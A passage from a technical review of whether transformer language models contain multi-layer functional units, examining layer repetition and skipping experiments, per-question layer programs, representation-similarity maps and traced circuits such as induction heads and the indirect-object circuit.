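They then fed the average back into the same parallel layers several times. This improved the scores, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M, the number of parallel layers. They suggested that some layers add nothing until another layer has supplied the right input. But each parallel pass adds only 1/M of what the layers would add together, so about M passes would be needed to restore the normal amount even if no layer depended on another's output.

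They also tried to improve Llama2-7B by repeating layers two or three times, but its scores stayed below those of the original model. Fixed repeats have improved some other models.

In the same year, Gromov and colleagues reported that removing up to about half of a model's layers had little effect on question answering after light retraining. This result is more relevant to pruning than to whether blocks of layers are functional units, because retraining lets the remaining layers adapt to the gap. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning improved Llama2-7B's performance when less than 30% of its layers were missing and reduced it beyond that.

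### Redundant by which test?

Middle layers look redundant in these studies, but whether a given layer looks redundant depends on how one tests it. Garcia (May 2026) compared several ways of choosing a layer to delete. One used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' representations are. In Qwen3-8B, this method selected layer 7, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. Another method swapped pairs of layers and found the pair whose swap changed the model's predictions least. This led to the choice of layer 17, whose deletion raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Deleting a randomly chosen layer, layer 10, raised it by 6.6%, so in this case the layer chosen by similarity was a worse choice than the random one.

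A third test copied one layer's weights into another layer's place. For Qwen3-8B, it was an even worse guide to which layer to delete. It selected layer 32, whose deletion caused a rise of 11.2%. Deleting three layers caused a rise of 48.1% when the copying test selected them and 10.2% when the swapping test did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests selected different layers, but the rises were similar, at 39.1% and 40.3%. No single measure of redundancy seems to carry over from one model to another.

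Copying tests whether one layer can perform another's function, and swapping tests whether their order matters. Order is directly relevant to whether layers form a unit. In the earlier notation, running layer A before layer B rather than after changes the result by about J_b·a(x) − Jₐ·b(x). Apart from the sign, this is the same term that separates block-wise repetition (A B A B) from layer-wise repetition (A A B B). Swapping two neighbouring layers therefore takes little compute and gives an estimate of whether the two kinds of repetition would differ.

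In Qwen3-8B, layers 15–21 were the easiest to swap with one another. This region overlaps with the best plain repeat that Westerhoff and colleagues found, layers 18–22, and with the best damped loop, layers 13–19. However, none of the neighbouring pairs that Garcia tested in this model qualified as copies of each other. The layers in this region appear to make different contributions whose order matters little, which fits poorly with the idea that they carry out a fixed sequence of steps.

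Garcia goes further and argues that if two layers can be swapped, neither depends much on the other. A small difference shows only that the two terms are about equal, though it would be an odd coincidence if both were large. A better objection is that the swaps were tested on ordinary text. Sun and colleagues found that changing the order of layers hurt performance much more on reasoning tasks than on other tasks, so the same layers might be harder to swap during a calculation.

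### Two boundaries in Qwen3-8B

The repeat-and-skip map by Westerhoff and colleagues has two boundaries, at layers 6 and 25. The researchers interpret the collapse in accuracy around layer 6 as a boundary between two groups of layers.

Layer 6 may be indispensable by itself. Any block that crosses the boundary contains it, so skipping such a block always removes it. Garcia's results support this. Deleting layer 6 alone raised perplexity by 73.9%, compared with 9.6% for layer 7. Garcia also copied weights between neighbouring layers, and for both pairs that included layer 6, copying in one direction produced a value too extreme to compute. One unusual layer would explain the collapse under skipping even if the layers weren't divided into groups. It might also explain the collapse under repeating, if that layer makes a large change that the model can absorb only once. Running every block that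 starts at layer 6 and every block that starts at layer 7, then comparing the two sets, would help to decide between the two explanations.

The boundary at layer 25 is less certain. According to Westerhoff and colleagues, layers after it are largely redundant, and skipping them has a roughly neutral effect. But in a later experiment on the same model and benchmark, MMLU-Pro, they report these results:

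| Layers skipped | Accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | A (30.5%) |
| 20–23 | 13.1% | C (75.9%) |
| 24–27 | 17.5% | F (59.4%) |
| 28–31 | 27.2% | A (73.5%) |
| 32–35 | 43.5% | A (30.6%) |

Skipping layers 28–31 lowered the score by almost 17 points, so the effect wasn't neutral. The map covers six subjects and this test covers all 14, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The damage from skipping layers seems to decrease towards the end of the stack, with no clear cutoff at layer 25.

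The results in the table also qualify the idea that middle layers are dispensable. A model can lose the ability to choose between options and still predict ordinary text fairly well. Deleting layers 17–21 raised perplexity by only 46%, but without layers 20–23 the model answered C to three out of four questions.

### A program for each question

Repeating a fixed block treats every question alike. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced CoLa, which chooses a different path through the layers for each question, and by 2026 they had renamed it Polar. They call such a path a program. They divide the stack into segments of at most four layers, then skip, keep or repeat each segment. In a seven-layer model, repeating [2, 4) and skipping [5, 6) gives the program

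0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 6.

They look for good programs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more trials on branches that have done well. Westerhoff and colleagues, whose reproduction appeared in September 2026, built their own version. The search starts from the ordinary pass. In each trial it adds one edit, a skip or a repeat, to an existing program and runs the model on the question. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the result counts towards every program on the branch. The search extends the branch with the highest value of

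R/v + √2·√(ln V / v) − 5·n/D,

where R is the branch's total score, v its number of trials, V the number of trials on the whole tree, n the number of layers that the program runs and D the model's normal depth. The first term rewards success, the second favours branches with few trials, and the third penalises long programs. In Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, each additional layer costs about 0.14, so the search leans heavily towards short programs.

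Qwen3-8B normally answered 48.6% of the easiest mathematics questions correctly, but with 200 trials per question, the search found a program that produced the right answer for 88.5%. On the hardest of five levels, the figures were 11.2% and 46.7%. However, the search needs the correct answer to recognise success, and in 200 trials even random disturbances would sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one.

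Testing a fixed set of programs is more informative because it removes the search for each question. For each model and level, Westerhoff and colleagues ranked the programs by how many questions they had solved, then ran the top 100 on all questions. On average, at least one of the 100 solved 72% of the questions, compared with 28% for the ordinary pass. When the set was chosen on some questions and tested on others, the figure was 71%, so the programs carry over to new questions. But running 100 programs gives the model 100 attempts at each question, while the ordinary pass gives it one. With five attempts each, the set solved 43% and ordinary random sampling from the unaltered model solved 37%, so the advantage remains but is much smaller.

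The programs mostly seem to make small corrections to answers that were already close. Westerhoff and colleagues had another language model judge whether each wrong answer was related to the correct one, for example by being close in size or having the wrong sign. The search corrected 63.7% of the related answers and 40.6% of the unrelated ones.

### Lucky letters and repaired formats

Multiple-choice questions allowed a stricter check. The search found programs that corrected Qwen3-8B on 6,866 questions from MMLU-Pro, and Westerhoff and colleagues then shuffled the answer options without changing their content. The programs' accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%, while the ordinary pass's accuracy across the whole benchmark went from 42.2% to 41.9%. Most of the programs had pushed the model towards a letter that happened to be correct rather than towards the content of the right answer.

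The same test would be worth running on the best plain repeat in this model. Westerhoff and colleagues selected layers 18–22 from 666 possible blocks by accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions. A repeat that changes how often the model picks each answer letter could gain a little accuracy with one order of the options and lose it with another.

Polar's router picks a program without any search, and its gains came from repairing badly formatted answers. Li and colleagues' prompt caused the bad formatting. It included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, with the word "ANSWER" shown in the box as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder, including in 43.8% of its replies on one set of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-3B usually began to reason instead and reached the 50-token limit before it wrote a box.

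The clearest case is Qwen2.5-3B on ASDiv, a set of 2,305 arithmetic word problems. All runs use the original prompt and the 50-token limit unless the table notes a change.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Router chooses the program | 6.8% |
| One fixed program for all questions | 56.8% |
| One worked example added to the prompt | 68.1% |
| Limit raised to 512 tokens | 89.8% |

A fixed rearrangement of layers raised accuracy by more than 56 points, slightly more than xlayn's gain on logical deduction with Devstral. On every question that the rearranged model newly answered correctly, the unaltered model had run out of tokens before giving an answer. The rearranged model improved because it wrote its answer first, not because it solved harder problems. Adding a single example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?", raised accuracy even more without changing the layers.

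Westerhoff and colleagues found the same thing on Li and colleagues' mathematics questions, where neither the router nor the fixed program gained anything if the unaltered model had given a usable answer. This is the best demonstration so far that rerunning layers can produce a large gain just by changing the format of the answers. A simple check for Ng's and xlayn's experiments would be to see whether their gains remain on the questions that the unaltered model answered in a usable form.

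On the hardest mathematics questions, Qwen3-32B gained more from a higher token limit than from the fixed program. The program raised accuracy from 5.6% to 12.6% within the 50-token limit, but the unaltered model reached 37.0% when it could use 1,024 tokens.

Westerhoff and colleagues used a better prompt and their own search, and counted a question as solved if any of the router's top five choices answered it correctly. With this setup, the router solved more questions than the ordinary pass. But it chose from at most 26 programs, and on MMLU-Pro from only five: the ordinary pass and the four skips in the table of skipped layers above. At least one of the five gave the right answer on 62.5% of the questions. The ordinary pass plus four fixed guesses (A, B, C and D) did as well, at 62.8%.

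### Do successful programs share edges?

If the stack contains functional units, programs that help on different questions should often start and end their edits at the same layers. Westerhoff and colleagues report how often successful programs skip or repeat each layer, but not how often an edit starts or ends there. The evidence they do give is mostly against the existence of such units.

Of the 25 programs that solved the most mathematics questions at one difficulty level with Qwen3-8B, all but the ordinary pass edit a single block. These blocks are spread over many parts of the stack but tend to avoid the sensitive areas around layers 6 and 25. This agrees with the map of the same model, but it doesn't show that the edited blocks share the edges of a useful block. In five of the six models, successful programs repeated layers from almost the whole stack at every level of difficulty.

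The lengths of the edits don't suggest units either. Qwen3-8B has 138 blocks of one to four layers, of which 36 are single layers. If length made no difference, about 26% of the edits in successful programs would be single layers, and about 51% would cover at most two. In the shortest successful programs, the figures were 32.6% and 58.5%. If the model had units of three or four layers, edits of that length should have been more common than chance, but they were slightly less common.

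Successful programs contained about two edits on average. When Westerhoff and colleagues undid one edit in a program with several, the correction disappeared in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. This fragility doesn't show that neighbouring layers form a block, because the edits in a program can lie far apart and a lucky correction would be fragile too. The tested cases may also understate the fragility, because the search tends to build on programs that already work, and undoing the latest edit restores one of those. A test of whether neighbouring layers form a unit would remove one layer from the edge of a single edit and leave the rest in place.

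Shared edges could also appear for reasons unrelated to the model. Li and colleagues' search used the same random seed for every question, so it tried the same edits in the same order each time. With this shared seed, the most common successful program for Qwen3-8B worked for 60.7% of the questions at the easiest level. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave each question its own seed, the figure fell to 0.9%. Similarly, the four skips in the router's menu for MMLU-Pro start at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32, probably because long runs of unchanged layers were split into groups of four in the router's training data.

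The system also limits segments to four layers, so no program can run a seven-layer block twice from beginning to end, as Ng did. A program can repeat two neighbouring segments, but it runs the first one twice before it starts the second. The system could therefore miss a seven-layer unit even if one exists.

Westerhoff and colleagues have released every program that their search evaluated, together with its result, so other researchers can count the edges directly. The fairest count would use only programs with a single edit and compare how often each starting and ending layer occurs among the successes and among the failures. Without that comparison, layers that the search tried more often would look like edges. On the easiest level alone, the search tried about 29 single-edit programs for each of 2,000 questions with Qwen3-8B, or about 58,000 in total. That should be enough to reveal a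 strong edge if one exists within blocks of up to four layers.

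## Similarity between layers' representations

Researchers can also study a model's layers without altering them, by recording the residual stream after each layer during an ordinary forward pass and comparing the recordings. In his second article, Ng used such comparisons to explain why a model still works when its middle layers are run twice. Other researchers have mapped the similarity between every pair of layers, and some of these maps show square blocks that look a lot like the units he proposed.

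### Two measures

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. For u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length but keeps everything the vectors have in common. If the vectors of all texts share one large component at some layer, all texts look alike there.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers over a whole set of inputs. Let X be a table of the first layer's vectors, with one row per input, and let Y be the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's average,

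CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA can also be computed from the matrix XXᵀ, which lists how similar each input is to every other input at the first layer, and YYᵀ, which does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two lists, and it runs from 0 to 1.

CKA ignores overall scale and rotation. Suppose a layer applied the same rotation to every vector, turning each by 90 degrees. The cosine between a text's old and new vectors would be 0, but CKA would be 1, because the texts would keep their positions relative to one another. A later layer that reads particular directions could not use the rotated vectors. Cosine similarity is therefore a better guide to whether one layer can use another's output, while CKA shows whether two layers arrange the inputs in the same way. *Unraveling Syntax*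 (2025) points out that a high CKA doesn't identify which features the two representations share.

### One sentence in three forms

After reading Ng's first article, Evan Maunder ran one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64, and used cosine similarity to compare the model's representations of the three versions at every layer. According to *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the representations converged in the first few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle layers and diverged again at the end. Ng's idea that models translate into and out of a common internal form predicts this pattern.

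But Maunder's three inputs all meant the same thing, so the test couldn't show whether they converged because of their meaning or because all texts have similar representations in the middle layers. Ng's follow-up on Qwen3.5-27B suggests that the second reason matters a lot. He used a statement about photosynthesis and a line of poetry about the moon over the sea, each in English and Chinese. By about layer 5, all six pairs had a similarity close to 1, even those that differed in both language and content.

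The remaining differences in similarity depended more on content than on language. Pairs with the same content in different languages had an average similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for pairs in the same language with different content and 0.835 for pairs that shared neither. From roughly layer 15, the two poems were closer to each other than the English poem was to the English fact. "Content" is a loose term here because the facts and the poems differ in subject, genre and vocabulary, although Ng describes all four texts as being on the same subject.

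To make the differences easier to see, Ng subtracted the average of the four vectors at each layer and computed the cosines again. He saw three phases in the new plot:

- Encoding, layers 0–5: texts in the same language are the most similar.
- Reasoning, layers 10–50 or so: texts with the same content are the most similar.
- Decoding, layers 55–64 or so: similarity across languages drops sharply.

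The model's last layer is 63, so he probably counts the vectors that enter layer 0 as a separate first point.

### What subtracting the average does

In the middle phase, the curves for same-content and same-language pairs moved in opposite directions. Ng concluded that the model actively separates a text's content from its language. However, much of this opposition results from the subtraction.

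Let v₁ to v₄ be the four vectors after subtraction. They must add up to zero, so

0 = |v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄|² = |v₁|² + |v₂|² + |v₃|² + |v₄|² + 2D,

where D is the sum of the six dot products between pairs. If all four vectors have length r, then D is r² times the sum of the six cosines, which gives

0 = 4r² + 2r² × (sum of the six cosines).

The cosines therefore add up to −2 and average −1/3. For n vectors of equal length that sum to zero, the average is −1/(n − 1), so some pairs must have negative cosines in any model.

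The constraint is tighter with four texts. Since v₁ + v₂ is the opposite of v₃ + v₄, the cosine between v₁ and v₂ must equal the cosine between v₃ and v₄. The six curves therefore reduce to three, whose values always add up to −1, so when the same-content curve rises, the sum of the other two must fall by the same amount. Real vectors differ somewhat in length, so Ng's plot need not follow this exactly.

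The arithmetic doesn't determine which curve is higher, so the plot still supports the claim that content matters more than language in the middle layers. It doesn't show that the model is pushing the two apart.

### More languages, code and mathematics

Ng repeated the test on a larger scale in his third article, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026). He wrote sentences on eight topics in eight languages and ran all 64 through Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. In all four models, language dominated in the early layers, content in the middle layers and language again in the last layers. When he plotted the sentences along the two directions in which they varied most, they also clustered by language, then by topic, then by language again.

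The pattern across eight topics is much better evidence than the first test, which used only one fact and one poem and could have reflected their quirks. Ng acknowledges that 64 sentences are only a proof of concept, and that the models may have learned a shared representation from translated texts in their training data. That would explain how the shared representation arose, but wouldn't be evidence against it.

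The March 2026 version of the article reports average similarities of 0.902, 0.891 and 0.829 for Qwen3.5-27B and attributes them to the centred vectors. That attribution is almost certainly a mistake. The figures imply an average of 0.844 over all 2,016 pairs, but 64 centred vectors of equal length must have an average similarity of −1/63, or about −0.016. Only a few sentences with far longer vectors than the rest could raise the average so much. The figures are also close to those for the raw vectors in the first test.

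If the similarities are raw, we can calculate how centring would change them. The table assumes a single layer with exactly these raw similarities and vectors of equal length.

| Pairs | Four texts, raw | Four texts, centred | 64 sentences, raw | 64 sentences, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 0.920 | 0.12 | 0.902 | 0.36 |
| Same language, different content | 0.882 | −0.30 | 0.891 | 0.29 |
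| Both different | 0.835 | −0.82 | 0.829 | −0.11 |

With four texts, centring widens the gap between the first two rows from 0.038 to 0.42. With 64 sentences, the similarity of same-language pairs becomes positive, so their negative value in the four-text test is weak evidence about the model. Before centring, same-content pairs are only 0.011 more similar than same-language pairs, but the average probably includes the early and late layers, where same-language pairs are more similar.

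The phase boundaries also changed between articles. In the second article, Ng placed the end of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning phase at about layer 50 and the start of decoding at about layer 55. In the third, he placed both at about layer 45. Because these boundaries shift by five or ten layers with a different set of sentences, they can't locate the edge of a unit.

Ng then tried 12 topics, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, each written as an English sentence, a Python function and a LaTeX formula. The functions mostly used single-letter variables, so the model couldn't match them to the sentences by their words. In the early layers of MiniMax M2.5, samples in the same format had by far the most similar representations. Samples on the same topic became about as similar around layer 25 and slightly more similar between about layers 27 and 33, but same-format samples were clearly more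 similar again after layer 52. The model seems to represent both format and topic through most of its middle layers, though Ng calls the result unambiguous.

After centring, the score of pairs that share neither format nor topic has to be negative whenever the other two averages are positive. He also takes this negative score as confirmation that the model still distinguishes between topics, but its sign adds no evidence beyond those two averages.

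### Blocks in similarity maps

Repeating layers [24, 35) requires layer 24 to use the output of layer 34. Comparing texts at one layer can't establish that these two layers use the same format, because both could represent content independently of language but in different ways. Comparing representations between layers addresses this more directly. Sun and colleagues found, using cosine similarity, that the middle layers share a representation space.

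The best-known blocks in maps of layer similarity come from image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections. In wide or deep networks, a long run of layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright square on the map. Smaller networks also showed the square when trained on less data. Wide networks without skip connections had it too, so skip connections can't be the only cause.

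These blocks don't behave like functional units. Deleting some of their layers caused little loss of accuracy, whereas a functional unit should stop working when part of it is removed. Training the same architecture from different random starting weights always produced a block, but its size, position and internal representations varied between networks.

The cause was a single dominant direction. One can write CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's vectors vary most:

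CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the variance along the first layer's i-th component, and uᵢ is a unit vector that gives the inputs' relative positions along it. μⱼ and wⱼ are the corresponding quantities for the second layer. Suppose the first component accounts for 80% of the variance in both layers and is identical in both, while the other 20 components account for 1% each and are unrelated between the layers. CKA is then 0.64/0.642, or 0.997, which is close to its maximum of 1 even though a fifth of the variance in each layer is unrelated to the other layer.

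In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced the dominant component to a small group of images. These images had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture. Leaving out the 10% of images with the most extreme values removed the block from the map in all three networks they examined, and in one of them 1% was enough. When they trained networks with a penalty on any first component that explained more than 20% of the variance, the block disappeared and accuracy didn't suffer, so it wasn't necessary for classifying images.

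Large language models learn from far more varied data, and Nguyen and colleagues say that language models need separate study. But one could run the same check on them with little compute, by leaving out the tokens with the longest vectors and seeing whether the blocks remain.

Blocks of similar layers also appear in some tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict a missing column of a table from example rows. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) found clear blocks in four of the six it studied. Cosine similarity was sometimes high where CKA was low. The researchers suggest this happens because some attention heads stretch certain dimensions. A large component common to all inputs could have the same effect, because CKA subtracts it and cosine similarity doesn't. Either way, where a block appears to end can depend on the measure.

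Balef and colleagues interpret the blocks as runs of small, incremental updates. They trained a model that applies a single layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model while using only 20% of the parameters. This result fits gradual refinement better than a sequence of different steps, though a newly trained model may not work like the original. They also found that tabular models tolerate layer swaps less well than language models do, so layers can have similar representations and still depend on their order.

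Other researchers use similarity to divide up language models for practical purposes. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) selects layers for speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them. If row l of the matrix M lists layer l's CKA with every layer, the score for the step from layer l to l + 1 is

δₗ = |row l + 1 of M − row l of M|.

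The paper treats large peaks in this score as "compartment boundaries", but a peak only shows that the representation changes quickly at that point, which could equally happen in the middle of an operation.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on compressing models by merging layers, argues that methods limited to neighbouring layers miss structure visible in the full CKA matrix. If distant layers can belong together, a method that only groups consecutive layers will produce blocks even where the model has none.

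### From similar layers to separate operations

A shared format explains why the middle layers can run twice, but it doesn't show that they contain separate operations. Ng writes that the reasoning phase matches the useful region of his heatmaps almost perfectly, but this phase covers most of the stack. Of the 2,080 blocks in Qwen3.5-27B, 820 lie entirely within layers 10 to 49, and the language comparison gives no reason to prefer [26, 34) to the other 819.

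Skip connections also make neighbouring layers look similar whatever they compute. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is one-fifth as long as the original residual stream and perpendicular to the stream so far. The stream's cosine similarity with its original value is then 0.98 after one layer and 0.88 after seven, whether the seven layers work independently or carry out seven steps of one operation. Comparing what each layer adds, rather than the whole stream, would be more informative. *Unraveling Syntax* compares the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward networks, but between independently trained models rather than between layers of one model.

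A block of similar layers may even be a poor place to look for a unit. In Ng's recipe comparison, the intermediate steps transform the material, and only the finished product has to resemble the original input. The largest changes could then occur inside a unit, while little might happen across a long run of similar layers. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a study of image encoders, says in its review of earlier work that high similarity can reflect reuse of the same computation as well as meaningful stages.

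Researchers who compress models often treat layers with similar representations as having similar functions. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA to find layers to merge. But in Garcia's test on Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer that CKA selected did more damage than deleting a random one. Similarity is also an unreliable guide to function when comparing different models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models by CKA and reports that models with similar representations can reason differently.

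The hypothesis is about what a layer would do if the layers before it were missing or ran twice. A similarity map is computed only from the vectors in ordinary forward passes, so two models could have identical maps even if the layers depend on one another in only one of them.

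## How known circuits are spread across layers

Tracing a circuit means changing one part of a model and seeing which other parts change, so it can show dependence between layers that a similarity map doesn't. For a few behaviours, researchers know which attention heads produce the behaviour and which layers they are in, so we can check whether the steps of a real operation fill a block of layers.

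### Tracing a circuit

Most tracing methods build on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. The first uses a normal, or "clean", prompt and stores every intermediate result. The second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task requires. In the third, the researcher copies one component's output from one run into the other and lets the rest of the model continue. If a clean output restores the right answer in the corrupted run, the component carries enough of the missing information. If a corrupted output ruins the answer in the clean run, the component was necessary.

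An attribution graph is a more detailed map for a single prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses graphs in which a trained substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the model's feed-forward networks. The transcoder represents their output using a small number of active features. Each active feature is a node, and each edge gives one node's direct contribution to a later one. Extra nodes hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the graph only approximates the model.

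Scoring a repeated block is much cruder than patching. Repeating [12, 15) reruns every head and feed-forward network in three layers, at every token, and produces one score. Patching can change one head's output at one token, and no layer runs more often than it did in training. Patching also doesn't favour neighbouring layers, because any component can read what any earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

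### Induction heads

The simplest case is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the pair makes B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains how this works. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so B's vector contains the information that B followed A. When A reappears, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to B and raise its probability.

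Induction heads form in attention-only models with two layers but not in models with one, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), silencing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads had little effect.

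Ng is therefore right that some operations take several layers in a fixed order, but those layers need not be adjacent. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, and clear induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

A circuit whose steps run in a fixed order may still work when one layer is repeated. The record that B followed A stays in the residual stream, so if layer 5 alone runs twice, its induction head can find the record again and copy B a second time. Ng's comparison to a recipe doesn't fit here, because a cook uses up the ingredients at each step, whereas a transformer normally keeps most of what earlier layers wrote.

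### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced a longer operation in the same model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This requires detecting that "John" appears twice, excluding that name and copying the other one. The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as part of the circuit and grouped them into seven classes.

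| Class | What the heads do | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect that a name has appeared before | Two in layer 0, one in layer 3 |
| Previous token | Record which token came before | One each in layers 2 and 4 |
| Induction | Also detect the repeated name | Three in layer 5, one in layer 6 |
| S-inhibition | Steer later heads away from the repeated name | Two each in layers 7 and 8 |
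| Name mover | Copy the remaining name to the output | Two in layer 9, one in layer 10 |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the copied name | One each in layers 10 and 11 |
| Backup name mover | Copy names if the main name movers are missing | Two in layer 9, four in layer 10, two in layer 11 |

The S-inhibition heads look most like a unit. They are the circuit's only heads in the block [7, 9), and everything after them in the circuit depends on their output. The researchers measured performance as the correct name's logit (its score) minus the other name's. This difference was 3.56 in the full model and about 3.10 when only the circuit worked normally. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit reduced it to 0.24.

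But those two layers have 20 other heads that this circuit doesn't use, and the S-inhibition heads take their input from layers 0, 3, 5 and 6. The whole circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 11 and uses heads in every layer except layer 1, so the only block that contains all of it is the entire model.

The circuit also shares parts with other operations. Induction heads, which copy tokens in repeated sequences, supply the position of the repeated name in this circuit, so repeating layer 5 to improve one of these behaviours would also affect the other. Most heads in the three name-mover classes also influence the predicted next token in repeated random sequences.

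The backup heads make it harder to find units by deletion. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Deleting an essential step of an operation could therefore cause almost no visible damage. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could have trained the model to work without some heads.

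The list of 26 heads is incomplete too. When some combinations of heads were removed, the circuit's gap differed from the full model's by as much as 3.09, so the model must have had other ways to do the task. The researchers also didn't trace the feed-forward networks. The model still performed well after losing any one of them except the first, but it failed when all those after the first were removed together. A complete circuit might well include layer 1.

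### Factual recall

Feed-forward networks matter most for recalling facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual prompts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") until the model no longer gives the correct answer. It then restores the original vector at one token and one layer, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

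In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the vector of the subject's last token at around layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of feed-forward networks and attention separately, across ten neighbouring layers at once. At the same token, the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

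Restoring a window of layers is a multi-layer intervention that predates Ng's, and its effect may also come from the layers' small contributions adding up. Meng and colleagues favour this explanation. They propose that each middle feed-forward network adds information about the subject and that a later attention layer copies the total to the end of the prompt. In their account, the order of the middle layers has no special role, and any one of them could store any given fact.

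ROME tests this by editing a single layer. It treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table and inserts one new entry, so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen subject. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. Storing a fact evidently doesn't require a block of layers, although the model may normally use several.

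Causal tracing does not necessarily show where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact and found almost no relation between the layer with the strongest tracing effect and the best layer to edit. This makes sense in a model with a shared stream. Tracing finds where restoring information helps, but an edit can add the same information at another layer, provided that later layers can still use it. For the same reason, the layers whose repetition improves a score may not be the ones that perform the operation.

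Friedman and Song edited several layers at once because earlier studies had found facts spread across multiple layers. They edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared attribution graphs from before and after. The features that disappeared at the end of the prompt were concentrated in layers 15–25. They also found that a single feature rarely changes an answer much, because several features share a concept, but a group of features can change it a lot. Ng takes a weak effect from a part and a strong effect from the whole as a sign of a block, but the features in such a group can be many layers apart.

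### When the first answer comes too late

Some questions require recalling two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied which layers perform each step. They inserted a token's vector from each layer into a separate prompt that asks for a description, and checked whether the model named the right person.

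The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the model answered correctly. In the example, the first answer is John Lennon, looked for at the last token of "Imagine", and the second is Yoko Ono, looked for at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Layers | First answer appears | Second answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
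| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the model completes the first step in early layers, passes the result to the end of the prompt and completes the second step in later layers. To test whether the result is passed on, they blocked attention between the token where the first step is completed and the last token of the prompt, in windows of seven layers. This test or one of two others detected relevant information passing between the tokens in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

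In three of the six models, however, the first answer became readable at the end of the prompt later, on average, than the second. Those averages cover different sets of questions, and the model may also use the first answer in a form this method can't read.

This sequence suggests why a model can store both facts and still answer incorrectly. Suppose the model first represents John Lennon at layer 18, but the information about his wife is in layer 12. Layer 12 has already run, and no later layer stores the fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which takes a token's vector from a later layer, puts it back at an earlier layer and continues the forward pass from there. For that one token, this amounts to repeating the layers in between.

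They tried back-patching on questions that the model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. Depending on the model, back-patching could repair 32–66% of these questions when applied at the end of the first step, and 36–62% when applied at the end of the prompt. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some repairs may be due to chance. They also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers, but that only means that for each answer, at least one pair left it intact.

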